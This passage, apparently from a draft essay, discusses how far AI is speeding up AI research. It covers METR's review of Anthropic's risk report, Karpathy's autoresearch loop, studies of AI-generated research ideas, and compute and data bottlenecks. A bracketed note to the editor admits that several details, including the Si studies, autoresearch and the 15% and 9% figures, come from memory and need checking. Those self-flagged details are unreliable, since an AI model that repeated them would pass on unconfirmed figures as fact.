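In a reply the same day, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that publishing what drove the speed-up would help competitors go faster. He summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, and he promised an analysis from Anthropic within weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his reply in full.

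In its public risk report in August, before a share sale, Anthropic understated how much AI was speeding up its research. It reported a speedup of less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Faster research impresses investors, but under Anthropic's safety policy it can also bring extra obligations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

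Several people who follow the subject had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to the blog thezvi. Its author was surprised mainly by other people's reactions.

### Seven hundred small experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a short program that gives an AI agent a small language model to improve. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and checks how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else. It can run about a hundred experiments in a night.

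Karpathy left an agent working on his own training code for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, and they also worked in a model with twice as many layers as the one the agent had tuned. Some fixed things Karpathy had overlooked, such as a missing scaling factor in the attention layers. The result is respectable, given that he had been tuning networks by hand for two decades, but it came mostly from careful tuning.

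Only about 3% of the agent's changes helped, but this didn't matter because each failure took only five minutes. At $2 per GPU-hour, 700 five-minute runs cost about $120. The agent needed little judgment about which changes to try, and it could see from the score right away whether a change had helped.

The same method would cost much more with larger tests. The median innovation of 2024 on Barnett's list took 1.2 × 10^23 operations, excluding negligible cases. That costs about $170,000 on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, so testing 700 ideas at that scale would cost around $118 million. OpenAI's whole budget for experiments in 2024, about $4.5 billion, would have covered 38 such batches. A single agent that kept up Karpathy's pace would produce enough proposals to fill all 38 in eleven weeks.

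Once an agent can propose and code experiments at almost no cost, either the compute to run them or the judgement to choose among them quickly becomes scarce. How quickly depends on whether gains in five-minute runs carry over to large models. They carried over to a model twice as deep, which is encouraging, but that model is still far smaller than frontier models.

### Ideas and judgement

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran the best-known comparison of research ideas from people and AI. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they asked experts in natural language processing to write research proposals and had an AI system write others on the same topics. Other experts, who didn't know which proposals were the AI's, judged those proposals more novel, though perhaps slightly less feasible.

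A proposal can sound good and still fail, so for *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) the same three researchers recruited 43 experts to carry some proposals out. They gave each expert a random proposal, written by either a person or the AI. Each expert spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, which reviewers again rated blind. Ratings fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

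This bears on Sutskever's question about why nobody is having any ideas. By 2024, AI could write proposals that seemed to relieve the shortage, but the results showed that it had given people more proposals to sort through. When Si and his colleagues had it generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct, which supports Sutskever's doubt about the value of a million copies of one researcher. But they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model more than two years old, and current models may well produce better and more varied ideas.

 

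[Note to the editor: the details of autoresearch and of the two Si studies come from memory, not from the supplied pages, and need checking. The 26% figure for research that Claude leads, Naam's argument and the growth rates of the public index come from the background summary, and the 15% and 9% credited to Cunningham and colleagues come from the section brief, so these need checking against their sources too. I left out Anthropic's comparison with ideas from 28 people and the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues because I had no page on either.]

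### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Faster research produces better models, which could make research faster again. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether this loop could keep accelerating by itself. They calculate that for that to happen, each further point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15%, and they estimate the actual gain at about 9%.

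The threshold can be understood as a break-even point. If each point takes 15% more effort than the last, AI has to raise productivity by 15% per point to keep the pace steady, which doubles productivity about every five points. If AI raises it by only 9% per point, doubling takes about eight. After ten points at that lower rate, each new point would take about four times the original effort but productivity would be only 2.4 times as high, so with staff and compute fixed, progress would run at less than 60% of its original pace.

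But staff and compute can also grow. Epoch AI estimates that the index has recently grown by about 14 points a year. Over 14 points, the required effort rises about sevenfold. AI provides a factor of 3.3, so staff and compute must provide the remaining factor of about 2.1. The world's stock of AI chips is growing faster than that. Progress can therefore speed up for years, as METR found at Anthropic, even if AI alone couldn't sustain the acceleration.

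The 9% could easily be wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. That increase, spread over 14 points, is only about 3% a point. Anthropic's polls would give a much higher figure, but they measure how fast people feel they are working.

### Naam's doubts and the supply of data

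Ramez Naam doubts that any such loop has started, and in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The public index gives him some support, since it rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the earlier trend.

Naam wrote before METR's report, which includes models he couldn't have known about, but the two disagree less than they appear to. METR measured one company's models on well-specified tasks, and the figure was only 1.4 when it included other developers. Models could improve twice as fast on tasks with checkable answers but hardly improve at choosing a research direction, which would make engineering less scarce while judgement stayed scarce.

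The supply of data might explain the same pattern. Patel and Han found that newer training text had improved small models' efficiency much more than newer training recipes had. If that holds at the frontier, writing training code faster speeds up only the smaller source of progress. AI can also help with data, by filtering web pages or generating problems with checkable answers. The outcome of a two-year research project is harder to generate, because the project takes two years to run.

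METR, which had access to figures on data efficiency, saw no sign that data would stop progress within a year. This is evidence against an imminent data shortage at Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence about tasks outside the index, for which good data is hardest to make.

### Where a shortage would show

When the human staff is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 0.5, adding processors eventually stops helping. A laboratory that can run AI researchers on its processors can expand compute and labour together, so doubling its compute could double its research effort. Compute would then be more of a bottleneck than before, though any judgement the AI still lacks could also limit research.

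A laboratory's logs could show which input is scarce. Suppose a team proposed 20 experiments a week in 2025, ran 15, and found three improvements. With AI agents, it now proposes 200 a week. If it runs 30, finds six improvements and leaves 170 proposals waiting for processors, it needs more compute. If it runs all 200 and finds four, it needs better ideas or better judgement. If it runs all 200 and finds 40, but people have time to check only ten, it needs more reviewers.

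Companies could publish some of this without revealing their methods. It would be of little help to rivals to know how many experiments are waiting to run, what share succeed and how compute is divided between agents and experiments. Companies could also publish an index of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, with 2024 set to 100, which would help rivals just as little. Anthropic has already shown METR records of this kind, so an outside group could check the index before the company released it.
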